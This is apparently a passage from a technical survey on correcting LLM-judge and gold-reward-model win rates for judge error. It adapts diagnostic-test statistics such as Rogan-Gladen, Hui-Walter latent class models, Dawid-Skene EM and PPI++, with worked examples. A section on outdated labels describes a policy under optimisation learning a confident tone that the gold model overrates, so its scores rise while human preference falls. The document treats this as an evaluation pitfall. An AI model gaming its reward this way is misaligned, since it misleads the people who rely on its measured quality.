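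When the gold model has the same error rates on two policies, the correction enlarges the gap between them and the uncertainty in that gap by the same factor. A reported gap of three points might become five, but it is no easier to distinguish from chance, and the order of the policies stays the same. The correction can therefore change a ranking only if the error rates differ between methods, in which case each method's scores need to be corrected using that method's own error rates.

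### Correcting the measured accuracy of a test

Scoring a medical test or a reward model against an imperfect reference requires a different correction, because the goal is to estimate the accuracy of the test or model. Gart and Buck published one in 1966, and Staquet and two colleagues published another in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* shows that the two are algebraically equivalent. Both require the reference's sensitivity and specificity, and assume conditional independence, meaning that the results of the test or model and those of the reference are independent given the true label.

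Suppose that of $N$ patients, $E$ are positive on the reference and $G$ are positive on the index test, including $B$ who are negative on the reference. Another $H$ are negative on the index test, including $C$ who are positive on the reference. In Staquet's version,

$$Se_I = \frac{G\,Sp_R - B}{E - N(1-Sp_R)} \qquad Sp_I = \frac{H\,Se_R - C}{N\,Se_R - E}$$

One of the paper's examples is a study of anal cytology, which looks for abnormal cells, in patients with HIV. The aim was to find high-grade lesions, and the reference was a biopsy:

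| | Biopsy positive | Biopsy negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytology positive | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Cytology negative | 22 | 177 | 199 |
| Total | 62 | 199 | 261 |

If the biopsy is taken as correct, cytology has a sensitivity of 40 out of 62, or 65%, and a specificity of 89%. But an earlier study had put the biopsy's own sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. The correction for sensitivity amounts to using the Rogan-Gladen estimator twice:

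1. The biopsy was positive for 23.8% of all patients. The estimator turns this into 22.7%, or about 59 patients with lesions.
2. Among the 62 patients with positive cytology, the biopsy was positive for 64.5%. The estimator turns this into 85.4%, or about 53 patients with lesions.
3. Cytology therefore found about 53 of 59 cases, which is a sensitivity of 89% before rounding.

The corrected specificity is 96%. A test that seemed to miss a third of cases now appears to miss about one in nine.

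That conclusion depends heavily on the biopsy's error rates, which came from a study of gynaecological biopsies. The corrected sensitivity would be 75% if the biopsy's specificity for anal lesions were 95% instead of 91%, and 106% if it were 88%. The paper's 95% interval of 79% to 95% assumes the biopsy's error rates are exact.

The researchers also tested the correction on simulated patients. For each of several sample sizes between 50 and 1,000, they generated 200 datasets in which 30% of patients were ill. The reference was better than the index test in some simulations, worse in others and equally good in the rest. When the two tests were conditionally independent given whether a patient was ill, the correction recovered the true values in all three cases, although it needed more than about 200 patients when the index test was better.

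When the researchers varied the prevalence, the correction sometimes gave impossible values if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients were ill. At a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was more than five trillion. The formula divides by an estimate of the number of ill patients, which can be almost zero when the disease is rare. The correction can also fail on real data. In a study of children's teeth, visual inspection found early decay in 92% of teeth, although its assumed sensitivity was only 79.6%. The formula put the prevalence at 120%, because no true prevalence could produce so many positives at the assumed error rates.

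Shared errors are a more serious problem for reward models. The paper simulated a reference with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, an index test with 80% for both, and a covariance of 0.05 between their errors, and the correction failed. At a prevalence of 30%, the formulas give the index test an apparent sensitivity of 82%, close to the true 80%, and the correction would raise it to 101%. The correction assumes that the reference's errors have made the index test look worse, but the shared errors have already made it look better.

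None of this work concerns reward models, but the same algebra gives a correction for them. If a gold model has accuracy $g$, a reward model's accuracy is $(\text{agreement} + g - 1)/(2g-1)$, again assuming conditional independence. With $g$ at 0.79, the perfect reward model that agreed with the gold model on 79% of pairs gets a corrected score of 100%. The exact copy of the gold model gets 136%, which is obviously wrong. A wrong score is more dangerous when it is believable. For example, a reward model that is also 79% accurate, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the gold model's, would get 90%. A proxy's score shouldn't be corrected this way, because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels.

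### A correction that was probably misread

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* also tested a formula that Brenner published in 1996 and found that it did worse than no correction. For the cytology data, it lowered the estimated sensitivity from 65% to 50%. Sherwin suggests that the researchers misread Brenner, whose equations calculate a test's apparent accuracy from its true accuracy, not the other way round.

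The algebra supports Sherwin. The formula the paper attributes to Brenner has the same form as the one given earlier for apparent sensitivity. Putting an apparent sensitivity into it distorts the figure a second time, which explains why the result moved further from the truth. The simulation is still useful evidence about Staquet's correction, but it provides little evidence about how Brenner's equations perform when used as he intended. Sherwin derived his own correction and showed that it matches those of Gart and Buck and of Staquet.

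### Measuring a judge's error rates with human labels

So far the error rates have been treated as known. In practice, someone has to measure them. Lee and colleagues do this for language-model judges with a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. If people prefer the policy's response in $m_1$ of these comparisons and the baseline's in $m_0$, and the judge also scores $n$ other prompts, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

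$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{t^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Running the judge on more prompts shrinks only the first term. The other two come from uncertainty in the error rates, and only more human labels can reduce them.

If the gold model's error rates are 20% and a policy's true win rate is 0.60, the corrected score's 95% margin with 1,000 prompts and 200 human labels is about 10.6 points either way. This is twice what it would be if the error rates were known. With unlimited prompts, the margin is still 9.2 points. The uncorrected score is four points too low on average but varies much less. Its mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, is therefore lower than the corrected score's in both cases. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Matthias Greiner described this trade-off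 in veterinary epidemiology in 2003.

The 200 human labels would be more informative on their own, since counting how often people preferred the policy gives a margin of 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85.4%, even when the judge can score unlimited prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for the comparisons they studied, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it when judging GPT-4's responses.

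The interval works well when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

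Their Chatbot Arena rankings, mentioned earlier for the raw scores, show both the benefit and the cost of correcting. The table gives the share of the 100 splits in which each ranking matched the human one:

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Exact ranking, raw | Exact ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
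| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

For Gemini and Haiku, the correction removed a bias that had put some models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1's uncorrected scores already put the models in nearly the right order, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. The six models being ranked had human win rates ranging from 21% to 85%. Telling apart alignment methods that differ by only a few points would require much narrower intervals than this study's, which averaged between 18 and 27 points wide with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

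### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's win rate on a large set of prompts and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labelled sample:

$$\hat{t} = \bar{g}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{h}_{\text{lab}} - \bar{g}_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar{g}_{\text{all}}$ is the gold model's win rate for the policy on the large set, and $\bar{h}_{\text{lab}}$ and $\bar{g}_{\text{lab}}$ are the human and gold win rates on the labelled sample. Suppose a gold model gives the policy a win rate of 63% over 10,000 prompts. On 500 other prompts from the same source, people prefer the policy's response 56% of the time and the gold model scores it higher 64% of the time. The gold model overstates the win rate by eight points, so the corrected estimate is 55%.

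The correction works whatever pattern the gold model's errors follow, even if the policy shares them, because people have judged that policy's own responses. The labelled prompts must be a random sample of the kind of prompts being scored.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the gold model a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{t} = \bar{h}_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{lab}})$$

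A weight of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero ignores the gold model. Researchers choose the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. If the gold model is no better than chance, that weight is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator becomes unstable in this case because it divides by J, which is almost zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the approaches. They proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as the original version. For the gold model with error rates of 20%, a true win rate of 60%, 200 human labels and unlimited gold verdicts, their formulas give these margins:

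| Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

PPI++ makes 200 human labels about as informative as 308. This gain is useful but modest, given that the gold model's verdicts are free in this example.

Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 responses, with human labels on 20, 100 or 200 responses in each set. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

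They also tried real votes from Chatbot Arena, for Claude Opus 4 against three other models. Each pairing had 414 to 494 votes, and they used 10% of these (41 to 49) as labels. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide on average, so they ruled out almost nothing. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. But the labels alone would give an interval of about 25 points by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. The judges' J values were between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for much of a gain, and PPI++ also has to estimate its weight from those few labels.

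Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen for a different reason. The true win rate may differ between the calibration set and the test set, for example because researchers collected the calibration set earlier. Suppose people prefer the policy on 25% of the labelled prompts but on 50% of the test prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%. Prediction-powered inference gives 40%, because it applies the average gap between human and judge verdicts on the labelled prompts to the test prompts, and that gap depends on how often the policy wins.

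That advantage matters when researchers have to reuse old labels. But when they compare alignment methods, they can usually ask people to judge a random sample of each policy's responses. Both approaches are then valid, and PPI++ is the better choice because it is more precise.

### Putting bounds on the error rates

With very few human labels, the estimated error rates can be far from plausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by using constrained maximum likelihood. They look for the true rate, judge sensitivity and judge false-positive rate that together best explain both the human labels and the judge's verdicts. They keep the sensitivity and false-positive rate within ranges calculated from the labelled sample.

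For example, if a judge recognised 40 of 50 cases that people had labelled positive, the method would constrain the judge's sensitivity to between roughly 72% and 85%. These are 75% ranges, so the true value will quite often fall outside them. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias to reduce random variation. The ranges narrow with more labels.

They tested the method on estimating failure rates, such as how often a language model gives an unsafe answer. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the other methods that treated all responses as one group, including PPI++. A second version groups the responses by how confident the judge is and estimates error rates separately for each group. Its error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. If error falls in proportion to the number of labels, these gains are like having about 10% and 43% more human labels.

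The largest gains came when labels were scarce, which is when researchers most need help. But the method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to fit the model, while the paper's theory covers only fixed error rates. The theory shows that if those rates are wrong, the bias remains however much data researchers collect.

### Using one method's error rates for another

It is tempting to measure a gold model's error rates once and apply them to every method. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, people preferred method A's responses on 55% of prompts and B's on 60%, but the gold model reported 63% and 56%. Its sensitivity and specificity were 0.9 and 0.7 on A's comparisons, and 0.8 for both on B's. With its own error rates, A's score is corrected to $(0.63 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0.55$, which is right. With B's error rates it becomes

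$$\frac{0.63 + 0.8 - 1}{0.6} \approx 0.72$$

The correction raises B's score to 0.60 but widens A's false lead from seven points to nearly twelve. Dividing by J is meant to restore a true difference that the gold model has shrunk, but here it enlarges a bias. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. The gold model understates B's win rate by four points, and adding those four points to A's score gives 67%.

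Fiedler found an equally bad case with real models. He had two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. A judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. A third of the questions served for calibration. On the biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen:

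| Estimate | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma made a wrong conclusion look even more certain. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the false certainty, but the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model with the same total number of labels as the correction with shared error rates, but it overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

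Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. A clear difference is a good reason not to share error rates, as in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and their J values were not clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

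This check would also miss the problem with methods A and B, because J is 0.6 for both. Only the separate sensitivities and specificities, which Fiedler also asks researchers to report, would reveal it. In his formula for the bias, differences in sensitivity and specificity add up when they go in opposite directions, as they do when a gold model favours one method's style.

One way to share labels more safely is to correct within groups of similar responses. Lee and colleagues propose estimating error rates separately for short and long responses, for example, and then averaging the results. If length is the only reason the gold model's error rates differ between two methods, the rates within each group will be the same for both. But researchers have to know what causes the bias, and they need enough labels in each group. If the gold model is also biased towards a confident tone, grouping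 by length won't remove that bias.

### Labels that go out of date

The gold model's error rates on a policy can also change as the policy trains. Suppose a team collects human labels early on, when people prefer the policy on 60% of prompts and the gold model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. The policy's win rate under the gold model is 56%, which the team correctly adjusts to 60%. With further optimisation, the policy learns a confident tone that the gold model overrates. People now prefer the policy on only 55% of prompts, but sensitivity is now 0.9 and specificity 0.7, so the win rate under the gold model rises to 63%. If the team still used the error rates estimated from the old labels, it would adjust this to 72% and conclude that the policy had gained 12 points, when human preference for it had fallen by 5.

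This is overoptimisation, and the outdated correction makes it harder to notice. Fiedler warns that a mismatch between the labelled responses and the ones being scored can bias even a correction made separately for each model, and that his checks wouldn't detect it. His experiments didn't involve further training, but optimisation against a reward model is an obvious way to produce such a mismatch. A team therefore needs a new random sample of human labels for each method, and another whenever it optimises a policy substantially further.

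### The cost in human labels

Without a gold model, a team needs the 1,500 human judgments per policy calculated earlier to detect a true gap of five points. With unlimited gold verdicts, the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply these numbers, assuming that sensitivity and specificity both equal the gold model's accuracy:

| Gold model's accuracy | Labels per policy with PPI++ | Labels per policy with Rogan-Gladen |
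|---|---|---|
| 57.3% | 1,470 | 70,000 |
| 80% | 970 | 2,700 |
| 90% | 550 | 860 |

At AlpacaFarm's price, PPI++ with the 80% gold model would cut the cost of comparing two methods from $900 to about $580. That saving of about $320 is small compared with the cost of many training runs. A gold model with 57% accuracy saves almost nothing, and using it with Rogan-Gladen would cost far more than not using it.

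The cost rises quickly when a team follows policies through training, as Gao and colleagues did. PPI++ with the 80% gold model needs about 1,500 human labels to estimate a win rate near 60% to within two percentage points. Doing this at ten stages of training for two methods would take 30,000 labels and cost about $9,000.

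## Estimating judges' errors without any trusted labels

Human labels for a full gold-model experiment can cost thousands of dollars. The problem is often harder in medicine, because for many diseases no test can establish whether a patient has the disease. Epidemiologists handle this with latent class models, which treat the patient's true status as unobserved and infer it, along with each test's error rates, from how often several imperfect tests agree.

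### Response pairs as patients

When such a model is used in an alignment experiment, each prompt, together with the policy's response and the baseline's, corresponds to a patient. The judges are the tests, and the condition is that people prefer the policy's response. This kind of translation has a long history. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed their version of the model for errors in patient records. *Data coding models*, in the manual for the statistics package Stan, applies it to both human raters and diagnostic tests.

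Each judge picks either the policy's response (written 1) or the baseline's (written 0). Three judges can answer in eight ways, from 111 to 000, and the data are simply the number of prompts that show each pattern. Let $t$ be the true win rate, and let $Se_j$ and $Sp_j$ be the sensitivity and specificity of judge $j$. Under conditional independence, Menten and Lesaffre give the probability of a pattern $y_1,\dots,y_J$ as

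$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J) = t\prod_{j=1}^{J} Se_j^{\,y_j}(1-Se_j)^{1-y_j} + (1-t)\prod_{j=1}^{J} (1-Sp_j)^{y_j}\,Sp_j^{\,1-y_j}$$

The first term covers the prompts on which people prefer the policy's response, and the second covers the rest. Multiplying the judges' probabilities within each term is correct only if their errors are conditionally independent. For example, if the true win rate is 0.60 and three judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, all three will pick the policy's response on $0.60 \times 0.8^3 + 0.40 \times 0.2^3$, or 31%, of prompts.

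The likelihood of a whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all its prompts. Fitting the model means finding the win rate and error rates that maximize this product, which contains no human labels.

### Counting the unknowns

A single judge produces one number, the reported win rate, which depends on the true win rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, all of which are unknown. Many combinations of these three values give the same reported win rate, so the true win rate is not identifiable, even with unlimited data. Adding judges helps because the number of answer patterns grows faster than the number of unknowns. Two judges produce four patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so three are free to vary.

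| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one set of prompts | 1 | 3 |
| Two judges, one set of prompts | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two sets of prompts, same error rates on both | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one set of prompts | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one set of prompts | 15 | 9 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) introduces epidemiologists to the subject with two designs that have as many unknowns as independent frequencies, six of each in one and seven of each in the other. When the numbers are equal, the model can usually reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that its assumptions are right. With four judges, there are six more independent frequencies than unknowns, and researchers can use the extra frequencies to check the model.

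### Two judges and two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Their example was a pair of skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
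| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

An older shortcut, which estimates one error rate from each population, helps explain why the second population is useful. Tuberculosis was rare in the school district, so nearly all of the 537 people with a negative Mantoux test were healthy. The Tine test was positive for 9 of them, which suggests a false-positive rate of 1.7%. In the sanatorium, nearly all of the 918 people with a positive Mantoux test were ill. The Tine test was negative for 31 of them, which suggests a false-negative rate of 3.4%.

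The shortcut treats the Mantoux test as correct and needs one population with very little disease and one with a lot. Hui and Walter's model requires neither. It estimated false-positive rates of 1.6% for the Tine test and 0.7% for the Mantoux test, and false-negative rates of 3.1% and 3.4%. It estimated the prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis found false-negative rates of 3.3% for Tine and 3.0% for Mantoux. The model's false-negative estimates are close to these, but this comparison doesn't test its false-positive estimates.

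For language models, the two populations could be two sets of prompts, such as coding and creative writing, if the policy beats the baseline much more often on one set than the other. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) splits one dataset into two populations by the items' predicted scores, so that the outcome is more common in one group.

An experiment that compares methods already has two policies that could serve as the two populations, but competing methods often have similar win rates. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the two-population design can perform very poorly when the prevalences (here, the win rates) are similar. In the earlier example, the true win rates were 0.60 and 0.55, but the gap measured with a judge whose error rates were 20% was only three points. With 1,000 prompts per policy, the standard error of that gap is 2.2 points. The model relies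 on such gaps to separate the judges' errors from the win rates, so its estimates would be mostly noise.

### Three judges and one population

With a third judge, one set of prompts is enough. The algebra is again simplest for judges that ignore the order of the responses, since accuracy alone describes them. A vote for response A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and the truth is coded the same way. A judge's vote multiplied by the truth is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product is $b = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, which is zero for a coin toss and one for a perfect judge.

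Nobody can calculate $b$ directly without knowing the truth. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, get around this by comparing judges in groups of three:

1. Multiply two judges' answers to the same pair. The result is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Call its average over all pairs $E_{12}$.
2. The truth multiplied by itself is always one, so including it twice changes nothing. $E_{12}$ is therefore the average of (first answer × truth) × (second answer × truth), which equals $b_1 b_2$ under conditional independence.
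3. A third judge gives $E_{13} = b_1 b_3$ and $E_{23} = b_2 b_3$. Multiplying the first two averages and dividing by the third leaves $b_1^2$, so

$$b_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

Suppose the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of pairs and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The average products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives $b_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. Similarly, $b_2 = 0.6$ and $b_3 = 0.4$, which correspond to accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. A researcher who used the third judge as the gold model would have estimated the first judge's accuracy as 0.66 instead of 0.9.

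Accuracy isn't enough to correct a win rate, however. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the gold model was about equally accurate on methods A and B but put A, the worse one, first because its errors favoured A. Correcting that requires the full model with seven unknowns. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, describe a way to solve it using averages of products, which they take from work by Jaffe and colleagues in 2015. With answers coded as 1 and 0, and $J_j$ standing for judge $j$'s value of Youden's J, the solution works like this:

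1. The covariance between the answers of judges $i$ and $j$ is $t(1-t)J_iJ_j$.
2. For each prompt, subtract each judge's reported win rate from its answer and multiply the three results together. The average of this triple product is $t(1-t)(1-2t)J_1J_2J_3$.
3. Dividing the triple product by the square root of the three covariances multiplied together removes every $J$ and leaves $(1-2t)/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, which depends only on the true win rate.
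4. Once $t$ is known, the covariances give each $J$, and each judge's reported win rate then gives its sensitivity and specificity.

Method A's true win rate was 0.55, and its win rate under the gold model was 0.63. Suppose we add two judges, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. Method A's win rate under each would be 0.53. All three covariances would be 0.089 and the triple product −0.0053, so step 3 gives −0.20, which corresponds to a true win rate of 0.55. Each $J$ is then 0.6. The gold model's false-win rate is $0.63 - 0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.30$, so its specificity is 0.7 and its sensitivity is 0.9. These estimates match the true values and require no human labels.

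The averages contain random error. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin on method A's win rate would be about 6.5 points either way, similar to the margin from 200 human labels without any judges. With 10,000 prompts, it would be about two points. Running three judges on 10,000 prompts is cheap, so the method would be attractive if the judges' errors were independent.

### Two mirror-image solutions

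All these equations have a second solution. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same rates of agreement. In the win-rate version, the equations still hold if the true win rate $t$ becomes $1-t$, every judge's sensitivity becomes $1-Sp$ and its specificity becomes $1-Se$. Statisticians call this label switching. The model can sort the prompts into two groups, but we can't tell from the data in which group people prefer the policy's response.

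Researchers use an outside assumption to choose between the two solutions. Hui and Walter suggest requiring the standard test to be better than chance, and Lee, Ma and colleagues assume that more than half of the judges are better than chance. Both assumptions are reasonable for good judges and ordinary responses, but they become riskier if a policy has learned to write responses that the judges rate highly but people dislike.

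### Fitting the model

Solving the equations directly is awkward when there are many judges, when some verdicts are missing or when there are more than two possible answers. Dawid and Skene used the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure". It estimates the judges' error rates from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, then alternates between two steps. The first uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that response A is better in each pair. The second uses those probabilities as fractional labels to re-estimate the error rates. The algorithm stops when the estimates no longer change.

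Suppose the current accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and A and B are equally likely to be better. The first judge picks A and the other two pick B. The odds in favour of A are $\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 0.96$, a probability of 49%, so the best judge's vote counts almost as much as the other two combined. In the second step, the first judge gets credit for 0.49 of a correct answer on this pair, and the others get 0.51 each.

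The algorithm always produces an answer, even when the data don't determine a unique one. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two language models that classified code comments. With two judges and one population, there are more unknowns than free frequencies, so many solutions fit equally well. The researchers started the algorithm from 400 human labels and used priors that favoured accurate classifiers, and these choices must have largely determined which solution it reached.

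Bayesian versions of the model combine the likelihood with priors, which describe the values researchers consider plausible for each unknown before they look at the data. Lewis and Torgerson point out that good priors can make a model usable even when it has too many unknowns, but that researchers must be able to justify them because they can strongly influence the result. If the model isn't identifiable, that influence remains no matter how much data researchers collect.

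*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses priors to include human labels without treating them as infallible. Its priors for the automated judges' sensitivity and specificity are flat, so every value between zero and one is equally plausible at the start. Each item's prior depends on its human labels. An item with three positive labels and no negative ones starts with an average probability of 87.5% of being truly positive, which the automated judges' answers can raise or lower.

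The likelihood can also include human labels directly. *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) fitted a related model to 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The model's estimates of classifiers' performance had errors about a fifth as large as those of estimates from the labelled examples alone.

### What the model assumes

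*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists three assumptions behind Hui and Walter's design. Menten and Lesaffre add that all the tests must respond to the same underlying disease state. For judges, the four assumptions become:

| In medicine | For judges |
|---|---|
| All tests respond to the same disease state | All judges answer the same question, namely which response people prefer |
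| Tests are conditionally independent | Once we know which response people prefer, one judge's answer says nothing more about another's |
| Each test has the same error rates in every population | Each judge has the same error rates on every prompt set or policy |
| Prevalence differs between populations | The true win rate differs between prompt sets or policies |

The last two apply only when researchers combine several populations.

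An application to courtroom judges shows why the first assumption matters. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) uses data from 411 American trials for burglary or car theft in which both the judge and the jury reported a verdict. Gastwirth and Sinclair had treated the two crimes as Hui and Walter's two populations and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges about 1%. They also estimated that judges would convict 0% of defendants who were not guilty, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

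Taken at face value, these estimates make "guilty" almost the same as "guilty according to the judge". Spencer notes that a correct verdict can mean one that matches whether the defendant committed the crime or one that matches whether the evidence proved it. The model only finds two groups that explain the pattern of verdicts, and the researchers have to interpret them. With language models as judges, the hidden groups might reflect which response looks more polished instead of which one people prefer.

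To achieve conditional independence, Hui and Walter recommend tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Language models are rarely that different, and Shanmugam and colleagues consider the assumption implausible for a typical set of candidate classifiers. Without this assumption or a replacement, researchers can estimate only ranges for the error rates, not single values, according to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026).

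Assuming constant error rates is a problem even in veterinary medicine. According to *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, other infections can trigger the same tests and may be more common in some groups of animals than in others. In a comparison of alignment methods, assuming that a gold model has the same error rates on every policy rules out differential error, which is the main thing researchers need to check. A team can avoid this assumption by using at least three judges and fitting the latent class model to each policy separately, as in the calculation for method A, but can't avoid it with only two judges and two policies.

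### When LLM judges can rank models correctly

Most studies that use language models as judges aim to rank the models being judged, and a ranking can be right even when the scores behind it are wrong. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) works out when judges' scores determine the true ranking, assuming unlimited data and no human labels.

If each answer is either right or wrong, one judge is enough, as long as it does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model. This matches the earlier result that equal error rates shrink the gaps between win rates but preserve their order. Vossler and colleagues also allow for judges that favour their own answers. Two judges and four candidate models are then enough, provided each judge treats all other models alike.

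With three or more possible scores, the guarantee disappears, even if the judge treats every model alike. Here is a made-up example. A judge scores 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 40 | 15 | 1.70 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 1.80 |

If the judge is accurate, B is better. But suppose the judge is harsh and gives a 1 to half of the answers that deserve a 2. Then 80 of model A's answers deserved a 2, and its true average is 2.10, while B's is 1.90. The judge's scores fit both explanations equally well, and adding more answers or more judges of the same kind doesn't, in general, show which one is correct.

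This matters for experiments that report an average gold score, as Gao and colleagues did. A gold score can take far more than three values, so the average can put two policies in the wrong order even if the gold model makes exactly the same kinds of error on both. A win rate is safer for ranking because each prompt has only two possible outcomes.

Vossler and colleagues then built a Bayesian model that lets judges' error rates vary somewhat between candidates. They tested it on five benchmarks, three of which used 19 candidate models and two deliberately modest judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They compared it with bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to measure random variation but takes the judges' scores at face value. Coverage is the share of models whose true rank fell inside the method's 95% interval:

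| Benchmark | Coverage, Bayesian | Coverage, bootstrap | Rank correlation, Bayesian | Rank correlation, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 89% | 56% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| MMLU Pro (general questions) | 100% | 47% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 74% | 37% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 92% | 73% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 |

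The Bayesian intervals mainly improve coverage, which is much closer to the stated level because the intervals are wider. The rankings are only slightly better, and on two benchmarks they hardly differ.

The team also tested how much the rankings changed when they allowed the judges' error rates to vary more. On GPQA, SummEval and MT-Bench, the new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the original ones. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro. Many candidates had similar scores on Omni-MATH, so small changes in the assumed error rates reordered them. Policies trained by competing alignment methods are likely to have similar scores too.

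### Giving better judges more weight

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to several judges. The probability that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j \mid \text{judge } k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

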